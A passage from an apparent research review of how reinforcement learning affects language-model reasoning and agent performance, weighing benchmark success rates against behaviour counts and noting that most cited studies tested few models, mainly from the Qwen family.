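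These are counts of behaviour, like DeepSeek's word counts, and no experiment removed the extra checks to see whether they helped. The error-recovery measure also rises whenever the agent solves more tasks for any reason. Success rates are clearer evidence. On the ClawEval benchmark with its standard agent software, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 21.7% to 31.7%, while the share solved at least once rose only from 52.1% to 55.9%, which suggests better reliability. With Codex, OpenAI's agent software, the share solved at least once rose from 35.4% to 51.5%, but with three attempts per task it is impossible to tell how much of that gain came from reliability and how much from new ability.

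### Agreement from a small set of models

The studies agree that a model can routinely produce reflective words, written reasoning and tool calls that don't contribute to its answer. Those that compare a model before and after reinforcement learning mostly find that training changes which existing behaviours the model uses and where, as the repeated-sampling results suggest.

These studies agree, but they tested few models, most of them from the Qwen family. Zhang and colleagues ran their full set of tests on only one pair of models. Venhoff and colleagues studied four models trained with reinforcement learning alone, all from one project. The puzzle experiments focused on a 3B Qwen model, with checks on two other sizes and one Llama model. Guo and colleagues tested two agents, and the OpenForgeRL analysis covers one. The experiments that borrowed tokens or altered activations used only mathematics,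 so nobody has yet used these methods to show which decisions produce the gains in search or software repair.
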